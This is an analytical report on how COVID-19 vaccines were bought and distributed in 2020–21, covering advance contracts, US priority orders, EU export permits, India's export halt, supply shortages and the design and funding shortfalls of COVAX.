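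The poorest countries don't fit either, since many of them had no realistic way to buy alone. COVAX also let richer members fund the pool while competing with it for doses.

Each description calls for a different remedy. If governments would pool as long as they trusted others to do the same, reassurance might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government gains by breaking its promise, so the promise needs enforcement. If the strongest buyers gain by staying out, they have no reason to sign even an enforceable agreement unless it offers them something better than staying out. In 2020 the prisoner's dilemma probably described Canada fairly well, and the United States and the UK poorly.

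### What governments ordered, and when

Rich countries, home to about 1.2 billion people, eventually ordered over 7 billion doses, or about six per person. The government in the example orders about twice as many per person when it signs with all six companies.

The EU, with 447 million people, ordered roughly 2.6 billion doses, 1.75 billion of them from Pfizer and BioNTech. The European Court of Auditors counted about 2.4 billion doses on firm order in contracts signed by November 2021, or up to 4.6 billion with options and additional doses. These totals depend on the date and on how many options are counted, so comparisons between countries are rough. By September 2021 the UK had secured 417 million doses, about six per resident, and the United States had committed at least $28.2 billion to buy 1.7 billion. American purchases that summer included 500 million Pfizer doses meant for donation.

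Pushkaran, Chattu and Narayanan (2024), in *COVAX and COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*, compared vaccine purchases by the G20 group of large economies with those by the African Union's 55 member states. By December 2020, the G20 countries had bought enough vaccine for 90% of their population. A year later, they had enough for twice their population. African Union countries' purchases covered 19% of their people, and only 21 of the 52 countries with data had signed a contract with a manufacturer.

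The number of doses on order doesn't show when they will arrive. In April 2021 Taylor put confirmed purchases at 8.9 billion doses worldwide, of which high-income countries had 4.7 billion. Low-income countries had 770 million, roughly one for each of their inhabitants, but most of those people would wait a long time for a dose.

Agarwal and Reed (2022), in *Financing vaccine equity*, looked at the dates on which governments signed their contracts.

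| Income group | Number of contracts | Earliest contract | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 211 | May 2020 | December 2020 |
| Upper-middle | 135 | August 2020 | February 2021 |
| Lower-middle | 105 | August 2020 | March 2021 |
| Low | 8 | February 2021 | May 2021 |

Agarwal and Reed then tested how much signing later delayed a country's first delivery. They controlled for differences between vaccines and between income groups, because countries that signed late may also have chosen vaccines with production problems. They attribute 60–75% of the delay in deliveries to low- and middle-income countries to late signing. The rest of the delay affected those countries regardless of which vaccine they ordered or when they signed, and export restrictions may explain part of it.

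If late signing was the main problem, earlier money would have helped a lot. *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scholz, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that COVAX began talking to manufacturers in May 2020, at about the same time as governments, but lacked the necessary funds until September. The Center for Global Development cautions that while supplies were limited, rich countries might have outbid poorer ones even if the poorer ones had ordered earlier. The date on a contract also does not show when the buyer first asked for doses. A country may have signed late because it had no money, or because companies had no doses left to sell.

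### The African Union's place in the queue

The African Union's experience helps separate those two explanations. The Union set up a task team to find vaccines in August 2020 and a purchasing body, the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust (AVAT), that November. AVAT aimed to vaccinate 60% of every member state's population, according to UNICEF USA (2021).

Strive Masiyiwa, a Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire who led the search as the African Union's envoy, met manufacturers in December 2020. "We had money, we were willing to pay upfront, in cash," he said later, as quoted in Quartz's *The best explanation yet of why Covax is failing Africa*. The companies told him they had sold all their 2021 capacity. This is one side's account of private talks, and some capacity must have remained, because AVAT did receive vaccine in 2021, though the quantity was small and it came late.

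AVAT signed with Johnson & Johnson on 28 March 2021 for 220 million doses of its single-shot vaccine, with an option on 180 million more. The United States had ordered 100 million doses of the same vaccine nearly eight months earlier. The African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank) backed AVAT's purchase with a $2 billion guarantee and a $330 million down payment in April, according to UNICEF UK's *AVAT to partner with UNICEF in scaling up vaccine deliveries*. Monthly shipments began on 5 August. UNECA's *Africa announces the rollout of 400m vaccine doses to the African Union* (2021) put that month's shipments at 6.4 million doses and the target for the end of the year at almost 50 million. Africa has about 1.3 billion people, so even meeting the target would reach fewer than one in 25 of them in 2021.

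South Africa also had the advantage of a factory on its own soil. The drug company Aspen Pharmacare filled vials with Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and packaged them in Gqeberha, on the south coast. The plant could finish about 220 million doses a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Activists slam Johnson & Johnson for exporting COVID-19 vaccines from Africa* (2021). In August 2021 the *New York Times* reported that millions of those doses were going to Europe. At the time, less than 3% of Africans were fully vaccinated, while European countries had already vaccinated many of their people.

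IOL's *J&J vaccines produced in SA are being exported to Europe* put the exports at about 32 million doses. South Africa had ordered 31 million and was still waiting for most of them. It could not stop the shipments because its contract with Johnson & Johnson had required it to waive its right to restrict exports. A health department spokesman said the government was unhappy with the requirement. Despite these terms, South Africa paid $10 a dose, 15% more than the EU, and made a non-refundable down payment of $27.5 million, according to Chattu, Pushkaran and Narayanan (2024), in *Political Prioritization of Access to Medicines and Right to Health*.

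TechCentral's *EU faces backlash for importing Covid vaccines from South Africa* (2021) reported that the European Commission called the bottling arrangement temporary. Political pressure ended it within weeks of it becoming public, which secured doses for Africa faster than another purchase could have. On 2 September, Masiyiwa announced that doses finished in South Africa would stay in Africa and that millions still in European warehouses would be sent back, according to the Associated Press' *Vaccines made in South Africa to stay in Africa, says envoy*.

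Keeping the finished vials did not give South Africa control of its supply, because Aspen did only the last stage of production and depended on other countries for the vaccine itself. Bown notes that for part of 2021 a single plant in the Netherlands made the substance that both the American and South African bottling lines needed. Johnson & Johnson had also sent Aspen contaminated material from its American contractor, Emergent. African Business' *30 million Johnson&Johnson vaccines destroyed in South Africa* (2021) quoted a statement warning that this could slow vaccination across the continent.

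Buyers still needed money. The African Vaccine Acquisition Trust (AVAT) could not have signed without Afreximbank's guarantee, and many African governments never signed a contract of their own. But by the time AVAT had the money, other buyers had reserved most of the early doses, and it had no way to make them give any up.

### Did the early orders help everyone?

Defenders of the early contracts can argue that the contracts created much of the supply that other countries later used, since manufacturers would otherwise have waited for trial results before preparing their factories. Bown partly credits risky early investment for the speed of American production. US plants had supplied 103 million doses of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines by the end of February 2021. Worldwide, the Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca supply chains made enough vaccine that year for roughly 3 billion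 people.

This is a good defence of paying early. It also weakens the two-country example's assumption that capacity is fixed, since some of the factories would not have been ready without the rich country's order. It is less clear how much capacity the orders added. The European Court of Auditors could not establish how far the Commission's efforts had increased production, and found that the Commission set up a manufacturing task force only in February 2021.

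The American contracts also aimed to secure enough vaccine for Americans. US production stopped growing once that goal was in sight, and the country made about 1 billion doses in 2021, compared with more than 2.5 billion in Europe and 1.6 billion in India. Bown asks whether officials missed a chance early that year to combine other countries' orders into new contracts that would have paid for more factories. Shortages of ingredients might have limited the gains, but a government that pays for capacity can still choose how much to fund.

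The need for early investment also does not explain why governments kept their claims once they knew which vaccines worked. In the six-company example, the government has a surplus as soon as the trial results come in, and can release most of its orders and still vaccinate everyone at home. By mid-2021 European and American regulators had approved several effective vaccines, yet rich countries gave up few of their places in the queue. *Profiteering from vaccine inequity*, a commentary in the journal *BMJ Global Health*, cited a forecast that rich nations would hold a billion unused doses by the end of the year.

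More than half of the EU's firm doses came from the three contracts it signed after the vaccines they covered had been approved. The largest, signed with Pfizer and BioNTech in May 2021, was for 900 million doses in 2022 and 2023, with an option for 900 million more. Uncertainty about whether the vaccine worked cannot explain a contract of that size.

Nobody knew how long protection would last, either, or whether a new variant would require another round of doses. By the end of June, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson had each delivered only a third of the doses they owed the EU, and the Commission said that it relied so heavily on Pfizer because the company delivered. These were reasonable grounds for keeping a reserve in the spring of 2021, but much weaker ones at the end of the year, when 80% of EU adults were fully vaccinated and member states had received some 200 million more doses than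 they had administered. Some of those doses were donated abroad, but a country that relies on donations has to wait until the donor decides to give, while one with its own place in the queue can plan around a delivery date.

Governments could choose to give another buyer their place in the queue. In November 2021, 11 months after American regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine, the United States let the African Union take what officials called "our place in line" for doses. The United States said it had plenty for both first courses and boosters.

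## How export restrictions and priority orders held back doses and inputs

A government with vaccine factories in its country could use its legal powers, as well as contracts, to get ahead of foreign buyers. The US government made suppliers fill its orders first, the European Union made companies ask permission to export, and India stopped its largest manufacturer from exporting at all. Because vaccine factories bought equipment and ingredients from abroad, one country's rules could also slow production in another.

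### Priority orders in the United States

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and later extended it to other emergencies. The Act let the president require companies to accept "priority-rated" orders and fill them before others. Before the pandemic the Department of Defense placed about 300,000 rated orders a year, according to Bown, but few vaccine companies or health officials knew the system.

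The US Defense Priorities and Allocations System had two ratings. A DO order went ahead of any ordinary commercial order, and a DX order went ahead of both. DX ratings needed Cabinet-level approval, and in 2018 only 13 defence programmes had one, among them the Minuteman III nuclear missile and Air Force One. The COVID-19 vaccine contracts were rated DO.

A company with a rated contract had to pass the rating on when it ordered supplies, and its suppliers had to do the same when they ordered theirs. A supplier could not charge more for a rated order than for an unrated one. If filling a rated order meant breaking a contract with another customer, the Act protected the supplier from being sued. Companies that refused to comply risked fines, and their managers risked jail. However, a supplier only had to accept rated orders up to the quantity it had sold in the previous two years, and a manufacturer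 could not use its rating to stockpile supplies.

Suppose an American company makes 100 filters a month. A vaccine factory in India has ordered 60 of them, and an American vaccine factory then places a rated order for 70. The company must send 70 to the American factory, so the Indian factory gets only 30, half of what it ordered, even though nobody has banned exports. The company cannot ask the American factory for a higher price, and the Indian factory cannot win damages for the 30 filters it did not get.

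American customers could also face delays. Catalent, a contract manufacturer, had agreed to fill vials with Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. A rated vaccine order forced it to break that agreement in December 2020, and the drug ran short. Nobody knows how many other contracts companies broke for the same reason. The Act put US government work ahead of other customers' orders, American or foreign, but a foreign factory making vaccine for other governments had no such priority for its own orders. A rated order for AI chips could delay foreign buyers' orders in the same way.

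The contracts were a second barrier to exporting finished vaccines. The government owned the first doses that each company made in the United States, usually 100 million or more. Manufacturers could use supplies bought under a priority rating only for government orders, not for export doses. In its first contract with Pfizer, the government had promised not to resell any doses to a third party. Bown (2023) points out in *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic* that officials would have needed different contracts to share those doses through COVAX.

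A US health department spokesperson said in December 2020 that a company could sell its surplus abroad once it had met its American orders. That was legally correct, but officials did not make clear when companies would have met those orders. Bown thinks this uncertainty led Pfizer and Moderna to add more capacity in Europe than in the United States in early 2021.

Others had planned around American priority much earlier. Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*, write that companies learned from the contracts of mid-2020 that they would need factories outside the United States to supply other countries at the same time. British newspapers reported that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had blocked a partnership between Oxford University and the American company Merck because he feared the United States would hold back exports.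 Oxford signed with AstraZeneca instead.

Once some buyers have priority, others have a strong reason to want it too, as Pfizer's experience shows. The company refused a rated contract in July 2020. By December it was struggling to get supplies, perhaps because other vaccine makers had priority, and its chief executive asked the government for help. Pfizer got a DO rating that month, and in February 2021 the Biden administration extended it to filling pumps and filtration equipment.

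### Export permits in the European Union

In January 2021, AstraZeneca announced that low yields at a Belgian plant would reduce its early deliveries. The EU had no priority clauses to invoke, so it turned to trade law.

From 30 January 2021, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/111* required companies to get a permit before exporting COVID-19 vaccines or their active substances. Companies applied to the member state where they made the product. Officials there had to refuse if the shipment was large enough to threaten deliveries under the EU's own contracts. The officials normally had two working days to draft a decision, and if the European Commission disagreed, its opinion prevailed.

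The regulation required no permit for shipments through COVAX, humanitarian aid or any exports to the 92 lower-income economies in the COVAX AMC. It also exempted exports to close neighbours such as Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. The scheme was therefore aimed mainly at other rich buyers.

Italy was the first member state to block a shipment. AstraZeneca applied on 24 February to export 250,700 doses to Australia, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Request for authorisation to export COVID-19 vaccines filed by AstraZeneca*. Italy had approved the company's earlier requests, which were for small samples for research. This time it proposed a refusal, and the Commission agreed. The ministry's reasons were that Australia was not a "vulnerable" country and that Italy and the rest of the EU were short of vaccine.

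Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, said he could understand Italy's decision to block the shipment because about 300 people a day were dying there, the Italian news agency ANSA reported in *Australian PM 'understands' Italy after vaccines halted* (2021). The fairness of the block is a separate question from its legality, but it did send vaccine to a place with far more deaths.

On 24 March 2021 the European Commission tightened the rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/521* required officials to consider also how badly the epidemic was affecting the destination, how many of its people had been vaccinated, and whether it restricted its own exports of vaccines or raw materials to the EU, either by law or through contracts with manufacturers. The regulation named no country, but the description fits the American contracts and the British contract under which AstraZeneca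 supplied the UK first. Agence Europe's *European Commission tightens export authorisation criteria for Covid-19 vaccines* quotes Ursula von der Leyen as saying, "Open roads should run in both directions." The Commission also suspended the exemption for most neighbouring countries because it suspected that companies were sending vaccine through them to avoid the permit rules.

By then member states had granted 380 requests and refused one, according to *Commission strengthens transparency and authorisation mechanism for exports of COVID-19 vaccines*, a notice from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. Under the stricter criteria, they had still refused only one request by 12 October and had approved more than 2,700, according to a later notice, *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (2021). The approvals covered 832 million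 doses for 57 destinations, with Japan receiving the most. The doses Italy stopped equalled about 0.03% of that total.

These figures leave out requests that companies never made. After seeing what had happened to AstraZeneca, a manufacturer behind on its EU deliveries had good reason not to apply to export a large shipment. Even so, hundreds of millions of doses left the EU under the scheme, so it cannot have held back much of the world's supply. The scheme ended on 31 December 2021. The EEAS reported in *EU replaces COVID-19 vaccines export authorisation mechanism with new monitoring tool* (2021) that by late November the EU had exported over 1.3 billion doses, more than half of what it had made.

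### India's halt to exports

India's restrictions affected far more doses and mostly hurt poorer countries. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence, and COVAX was counting on the company for much of its early supply.

There had been warnings since January 2021, when the company's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, said the government had banned exports of the vaccine. The government denied it, but Brazil and other customers asked for reassurance. On 21 February Poonawalla wrote on Twitter that the company had been told to put India's "huge needs" first, and asked foreign governments to be patient.

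A wave of infections hit India in the spring of 2021, and vaccine exports stopped. Bown dates the restrictions from April through October. In those months the Serum Institute made over 600 million doses and exported none.

India had a much better case for keeping its doses than most countries that did so. It has about 1.4 billion people, and 600 million doses of a two-dose vaccine cover 300 million. Its hospitals were running out of oxygen in April and May. The export halt would have been easy to defend in those months under the fair priority for residents framework, which uses a bad influenza season as its benchmark. The case was weaker by the autumn, when infections had fallen far and the restrictions were still in place.

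Bown accepts that putting Indians first may have been justified on health grounds, but he argues that the Indian government confiscated doses that others had paid for in advance. The government gave its vaccine manufacturers no subsidies until April 2021. The Serum Institute had expanded in 2020 with its own money and with funding from CEPI and the Gates Foundation, in return for doses for COVAX. The United States had at least said from the start that it would keep the first doses made under its contracts.

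If donors expect this to happen again, they will be less willing to pay for factories in countries that might block exports, and poorer countries need those factories most. The lack of early Indian orders also affected how many doses there were to share. Poonawalla told the *Financial Times* in May 2021 that he had not planned to make more than a billion doses a year because "there were no orders" for more.

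### Bags, filters and lipids

Poonawalla blamed the United States for some of the Serum Institute's difficulties. His complaint was about the supplies that vaccine factories use up. Many factories grow cells in bioreactors, large tanks lined with sterile plastic bags that workers throw away after each batch. They then purify the product with special filters. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines also need lipids, fatty molecules that wrap the vaccine's genetic material and carry it into the body's cells.

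Demand for these supplies jumped in 2020, when dozens of factories began preparing to make new vaccines. In May 2021 a vice president of ABEC, a company that makes bioreactor bags, said it could deliver in 16–18 weeks, but that many customers reported waits of 10–12 months. A factory could not easily switch to another brand, because regulators approve the production process along with the vaccine. AstraZeneca made the problem worse by planning to use the same equipment and materials in all 20 plants that made its vaccine. This helped keep the product consistent but made many plants dependent on one supplier, Pall.

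A shortage usually raises prices, which encourages suppliers to expand. That incentive was weaker during the pandemic, partly because suppliers knew that demand would collapse afterward and could leave them with idle production lines. The Defense Production Act also stopped them from charging more for rated orders, which Bown thinks may have discouraged some from investing. He does not estimate the size of the effect, and several suppliers did announce expansions in late 2020 and 2021.

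Subsidies could have replaced the missing incentive. In October 2020 the US government gave Cytiva, a major supplier of bags and other materials, $32 million to expand, less than 0.2% of the $18 billion it committed that year to six vaccine candidates. The government also paid for more vials, syringes and needles, which were easier to identify as likely bottlenecks. Few other governments subsidised suppliers.

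Until suppliers could expand, military officers did much of the work of deciding which factories in the United States would get less than they needed. The chief executive of the supplier MilliporeSigma described almost daily contact with "colonels and majors". The officers knew from rated contracts what American factories needed, but they knew much less about factories in India or Europe.

In the spring of 2021 Poonawalla accused the Biden administration of an "embargo" on exports of vaccine materials. Executives at CureVac, Novavax and the Indian company Biological E. also complained, and Emmanuel Macron spoke of an American export ban. *The Covid-19 Vaccine Production Club* (Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues, 2021) cited a press report that the United States had restricted exports of bags and filters. Bown later called the claim of a ban factually incorrect because American suppliers had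 continued to export. He argued that foreign manufacturers were blaming the US government for problems caused by a shortage.

Bown is right that there was no ban, but the complaint had some basis, because an Indian order for bags could wait behind every rated American one. Priority also went to some of the wrong vaccines. Three of the six that the US government had backed won no American authorisation in 2021, while the Serum Institute was already producing a vaccine that many countries had approved. The US government removed the three vaccines' priority ratings in June 2021, after the international complaints.

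By then American officials were working with the European Commission and India to send some scarce supplies abroad, including to the Serum Institute. They also sent some to CureVac, a German company whose vaccine performed poorly in its final trial that summer. Nobody could have known which vaccines would fail, but officials who could see what factories in every country needed would have had a better chance of sending supplies where they would do the most good.

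### Why restrictions invite retaliation

Most of the trade in vaccine ingredients took place among the countries that made vaccines. Evenett and colleagues used regulatory documents to identify 20 ingredients and other items needed to make or distribute COVID-19 vaccines, then traced them in 2017–19 trade data. They counted 13 vaccine producers, treating the EU as one, and called them a "club". These producers bought 88.3% of their imported key ingredients from one another, compared with 68% of their imports of all goods. The ingredient share ranged from 76.4% for India to 98.7% for the UK. The figures predate the pandemic and rely on broad customs categories, so they are only a rough guide to who depended on whom in 2021.

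This dependence can discourage export restrictions. The EU could have blocked vaccine exports to the UK during their dispute over AstraZeneca's deliveries in early 2021, but it did not. The Pfizer vaccine made in Europe needed lipids from the UK, and if the British government had blocked their export, both sides would have had less vaccine.

Such restraint is fragile because, when a delivery is late, a government often cannot tell whether the factory produced less than planned or the host government quietly kept the doses. Evenett and colleagues describe several of these "murkier" measures, including slow shipments and contracts that give the domestic buyer priority. They draw on a 1984 model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, in which partners who cannot observe each other's conduct judge it by results and retaliate when the results are bad enough.

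Ordinary production trouble could lead a government to retaliate against an honest partner. Suppose the government starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its partner is secretly diverting doses. If the partner is diverting doses, a shipment arrives late 90% of the time. If the partner is honest, production problems make it late 30% of the time. After one late shipment, the chance of diversion is (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 25%. A second late shipment raises it to 50%, and a third to 75%. A minister who retaliates at that point will be wrong one time in four, and in those cases the innocent partner will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

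Better information would reduce such mistakes, but it can also reveal a real imbalance. The EU's permit scheme gave the Commission its first detailed figures on exports. The Commission cited those figures in its March regulation as evidence that European factories were sending large quantities of vaccine to countries that sent none back, and used them to justify the new reciprocity test.

Countries outside the club of vaccine producers had no supplies to withhold in retaliation, so Evenett and colleagues predicted in March 2021 that the EU would be more likely to restrict exports to them than to other producers. The EU's conduct only partly fits this prediction. Italy blocked a shipment to Australia, which was a producer, but one of only three that were not already major suppliers of vaccine ingredients to the EU. Blocking a small shipment there therefore carried little risk. But the EU exempted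 the 92 poorest participants in COVAX, although they had even less power to retaliate. The EU's dependence on other producers seems to have influenced its export restrictions, but it was not the only consideration.

India also halted exports, even though the Serum Institute depended on American bags and filters. The threat of retaliation did little for the countries that lost the most, which were mainly poor and had no vaccine materials to withhold. The United States did have them, but it responded to India's crisis by sending more supplies. International trade law gave the poorer countries little help, because it lets governments limit exports in a health emergency, and disputes at the World Trade Organization take far longer than a vaccine shortage. Later proposals for new trade rules try to address these problems.

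### Restrictions or real shortages?

The United States made more vaccine than Europe or India in the first months of 2021, but its cumulative output fell behind Europe's in May and India's in June.

| Producer | Doses made by the end of 2021 | Main restriction | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| European plants | Over 2.5 billion | Export permits from 30 January | More than half of EU output by late November |
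| India | 1.6 billion | Export halt, April to October | None from the Serum Institute during the halt |
| United States | 1 billion | Priority-rated orders and first claim on doses | More than half of output by the end of the year |

Bown's production estimates, from the data company Airfinity, count each dose where a factory made the vaccine itself, even if another country bottled it. They leave out China, which made enormous quantities of its own vaccines. The American export figure covers the whole year, so it doesn't show that almost all doses stayed in the country in the early months. By the end of June, Pfizer and Moderna had supplied the United States with over 360 million doses.

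Restrictions could do harm by reducing the number of doses in the world or by changing who got them first. Italy's block and India's halt only changed who got doses first, because other people received the doses. American priority orders kept early doses at home, and they probably also lowered output abroad by diverting supplies to vaccines that were not yet approved. But companies also built additional factories in Europe because they expected to be unable to export from the United States, and those factories later supplied much of the world. Bown notes, though, that workers at fewer, larger American plants might have learned to produce faster.

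The difficulty of making new vaccines seems to have caused most of the gap between what companies promised and what they made. Manufacturers had forecast 800 million doses by the end of 2020 but produced 20 to 30 million, according to an Airfinity estimate cited by Evenett and colleagues. The EU had no export controls then, and India had not yet stopped its exports. American priority orders were already in force and may have delayed some foreign factories, but they can hardly explain a shortfall of about 97%.

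Manufacturing failures continued to waste large numbers of doses in 2021. At an American plant run by Emergent, contamination and expiry led to the destruction of about 195 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and 105 million of AstraZeneca's. The total was about half the number of doses the Serum Institute made during India's export halt.

Researchers have not measured how much of the shortage came from restrictions and how much from real limits on production. Agarwal and Reed estimate that late contracts caused 60–75% of the delay in deliveries to low- and middle-income countries, which leaves 25–40% for everything else, including export restrictions, production failures and slow approvals. These causes overlap, because an export restriction could also lengthen the wait for a country that had signed late. Still, the estimate suggests that lifting every restriction would have left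 most of the delay in place.

More factories and earlier spending on bags, filters and lipids would therefore have increased total supply more than free trade alone. But the doses that India kept mattered a great deal to the countries last in line for vaccines in mid-2021. The Serum Institute would never have exported all 600 million doses, but even a fifth would have been more than twice what the African Union's purchasing body hoped to deliver by the end of that year.

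## How COVAX was built and where its design failed

COVAX had ordered many of the doses that India kept at home in 2021, and it had few other suppliers. Its founders had hoped to avoid this by pooling the buying power of rich and poor countries and signing contracts with many manufacturers. COVAX eventually had 193 participants, but most of the rich ones got nearly all their vaccine through their own contracts.

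### From donors' money to doses

Gavi kept donors' money for the COVAX AMC separate from the payments of richer members, called self-financing participants, who paid partly in advance. The plan for 2021 set aside about 950 million doses for the AMC countries and about as many for the self-financing participants. Gavi said this separation kept richer members' payments from subsidising the AMC, according to *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025). Richer members would help mainly by enlarging the pool so it could order from more companies and bargain for lower prices.

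Gavi used the money to sign advance purchase agreements with manufacturers. Once the WHO had listed a vaccine for emergency use, UNICEF and the Pan American Health Organization bought doses on the terms Gavi had negotiated. Gavi and UNICEF had signed such agreements before, but never on this scale or at this speed.

The name "Advance Market Commitment" (AMC) is a little misleading. An AMC is normally a promise to subsidise any company that makes a suitable vaccine, such as the $1.5 billion commitment donors had earlier made for a pneumococcal vaccine. COVAX never made such a promise, and its AMC became a fund for buying particular companies' vaccines. The familiar name helped with fundraising because some donors already had a budget line for AMCs.

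The WHO wrote the rules for sharing out the doses. In the first phase, each country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people. The WHO wanted those doses to go to health workers, people over 65 and people with high-risk medical conditions. In the second phase, countries at greater risk from the virus, or with weaker defences against it, would get more.

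Suppose COVAX has 9 million doses of a two-dose vaccine for two countries, one with 30 million people and the other with 60 million. The first gets 3 million doses and the second 6 million, enough for 5% of the people in each. If the smaller country has also bought enough vaccine for half its population, it can vaccinate 55% of its people, while the larger one can still vaccinate only 5%. The first-phase rule nevertheless gives each country enough doses for the same share of its population.

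COVAX followed roughly this rule until September 2021, without counting the vaccine that countries got elsewhere. It then began to favour countries with low coverage. In an independent evaluation for Gavi's board, *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) concluded that the earlier practice had made distribution less fair than it could have been.

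The population rule also ignored how badly each country was suffering. *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* compares Ghana, which received COVAX's first international shipment, with Peru. The two countries have similar populations, but by then Ghana had recorded about 700 deaths from COVID-19 and Peru more than 48,000. The criticism is fair, but past deaths don't reliably predict where the virus will surge next, as India's sudden wave that spring showed. Allocating doses by population also kept governments from having to argue over forecasts while people waited for vaccine.

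### What COVAX offered rich countries

COVAX presented itself to rich governments as insurance. A government that had backed one or two vaccines could be left with none if they failed, but as a member of COVAX it could still buy whichever vaccines worked.

The more contracts a government already had, the less this insurance was worth to it. In the earlier example of six vaccines, each with an even chance of success, a government with one contract can cut its risk of ending up with nothing from 50% to 1.6% by joining a pool that holds all six. A government that has signed with all six companies already has that protection. COVAX did hold a few vaccines that most rich countries had not ordered, so its insurance was worth a little even to them.

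COVAX also offered less than rich governments wanted. It initially planned to cover a fifth of each country's population and promised no delivery date, while those governments were promising vaccines to every adult. By the time Gavi settled the design, the United States, the EU, China and Russia had signalled that they would not buy their vaccines through COVAX. Cooper and colleagues found that Gavi expected rich countries to sign some contracts of their own but did not foresee how many they would sign or how quickly.

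The offer made more sense for countries with money but little bargaining power, and Gavi has defended including richer members on those grounds. Officials in Brazil valued COVAX as insurance. In Colombia, buying through COVAX was legally simpler than buying directly from a manufacturer.

To attract richer members, Gavi offered them an "optional purchase" arrangement that let them turn down particular vaccines. They could also order enough doses for up to 50% of their populations, while AMC countries were limited to 20%. Cooper and colleagues report that Britain pressed for the optional arrangement and that some donors linked their cash donations to it.

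These concessions were meant to enlarge the pool, but they also weakened it. Manufacturers value large orders because they can count on selling the doses, and that was less certain if COVAX's richest customers were free to refuse a vaccine. The higher ceiling also undercut the principle of treating countries alike. In theory, no country could go beyond 20% until COVAX had offered every other country that much, but the design left it unclear how this rule applied to members with a 50% option. COVAX did not restrict high-income countries' allocations until September 2021, and did so partly because of bad publicity.

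### Money that came after the first contracts

Gavi asked donors for an initial $2 billion in June 2020, a month after rich governments began signing contracts. Donors had promised more than that by December, but most had not yet paid.

| COVAX AMC funds | End of 2020 | End of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | $2.4 billion | $10.1 billion |
| In signed agreements | $2.3 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Received in cash | $0.4 billion | $8.2 billion |

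Much of the delay came from ordinary procedure, since many governments need parliamentary or other approval before they can pay. But Gavi's rules did not allow it to sign a binding purchase without the money to back it. Gavi could have bridged the gap with its core funds, but its audit and finance committee at first prohibited this.

Gavi therefore signed non-binding memoranda and letters of intent with some companies. By the end of 2020 manufacturers had pledged nearly 2 billion doses, according to Scholz and colleagues, but COVAX had binding contracts for only 370 million. The Serum Institute of India was to supply 200 million and AstraZeneca the other 170 million. The American government had secured rights to 800 million doses by August that year.

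COVAX then signed a contract with Pfizer in January 2021 for up to 40 million doses. Self-financing participants supplied most of the money because their payments had arrived first. At about the same time, COVAX announced that it was on track to deliver at least 2 billion doses that year, including 1.3 billion for the 92 lower-income economies, according to *Public health round-up*. Such announcements helped to raise money, but they also misled health ministries about what they would receive and when.

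### Weak obligations on governments and companies

COVAX worked through private contracts, most of them between Gavi, a Swiss foundation, and either a manufacturer or a government. *The global distribution of COVID-19 vaccines by the public-private partnership COVAX* (von Achenbach, 2023) points out that participating states had no power to make decisions in COVAX. They sat on advisory bodies, a council for self-financing countries and a separate group for AMC countries. The WHO's allocation rules were recommendations, and they applied only to the doses COVAX had.

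COVAX's contracts placed no limit on how much a rich member could buy elsewhere, and manufacturers were free to sell to whomever they chose.

Even the manufacturers that sold to COVAX faced little penalty for being late. Most contracts gave only indicative delivery dates. The EU's contracts were not much stricter, but the EU could take AstraZeneca to court and block exports from factories on its territory. COVAX had no territory where it could block exports, and it needed the same companies to keep selling to it.

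Several people interviewed for the Gavi evaluation believed that manufacturers had served richer customers first, partly because they paid more. No company has admitted this, and Cooper and colleagues say the evidence is not decisive. Factories also had production problems, and COVAX often signed contracts late. Outsiders could not check the claim because the contracts and delivery queues were secret. Chattu and colleagues consider this secrecy a more pressing problem than the use of advance purchase agreements. Publishing the queues would have let governments and journalists see which customers a company was putting first, though it would not have produced more vaccine.

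Gavi was slow to complain in public. It relied on rich governments for money and on companies for vaccines, and confidentiality agreements limited what it could reveal. It began to criticise hoarding and export bans more openly in late 2021.

The countries receiving donor-funded vaccine had firmer obligations. They had to accept liability for harm the vaccines caused and protect Gavi and its partners from claims. These terms kept vaccine from some of the people COVAX most wanted to reach. COVAX had set aside 5% of the AMC's funds for refugees and others whom national programmes might miss, with humanitarian agencies giving the injections. The agencies could not afford to take on the liability, and the manufacturers' waivers came late.

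### How the European Union pooled its purchases

The EU's members gave a central body more power over their vaccine purchases. They authorised the European Commission to negotiate for all of them, agreed not to hold separate talks with the same manufacturers, and decided to share the doses by population. Germany, home of Pfizer's partner BioNTech, might well have got vaccine sooner by buying alone, but its share depended on its population.

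Von Achenbach sees the scheme as an expression of solidarity within a political community. EU countries already had a common budget, common courts and decades of practice making joint decisions. The wealth gap between members is also far smaller than the gap between, say, Canada and Malawi. COVAX asked governments to trust a new body in which they had no vote during an emergency.

The European scheme shows that governments will give up some control over vaccines if other governments are bound by the same rules. But it also turned 27 buyers into one very strong competitor to COVAX. According to Gruszczynski and Wu, the four-country alliance that preceded the scheme had planned to set aside some vaccine for low-income countries. The EU later exempted COVAX shipments from its export permits and gave money to the AMC, but it did not give health workers elsewhere priority over its own healthy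 adults.

### Reliance on the Serum Institute

COVAX's most important early decision was to help the Serum Institute of India expand. Gavi ordered 100 million doses in the summer of 2020 and another 100 million in September, at $3 each. It paid half the price, $300 million, in advance so that the company could build more capacity. Gavi did not yet have that much money, so the Gates Foundation took on the risk.

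COVAX had good reasons to place the order. The company had supplied Gavi for years and was licensed to make the AstraZeneca and Novavax vaccines, which suited countries without very cold freezers. Unlike most of COVAX's contracts, this one clearly added to the world's supply.

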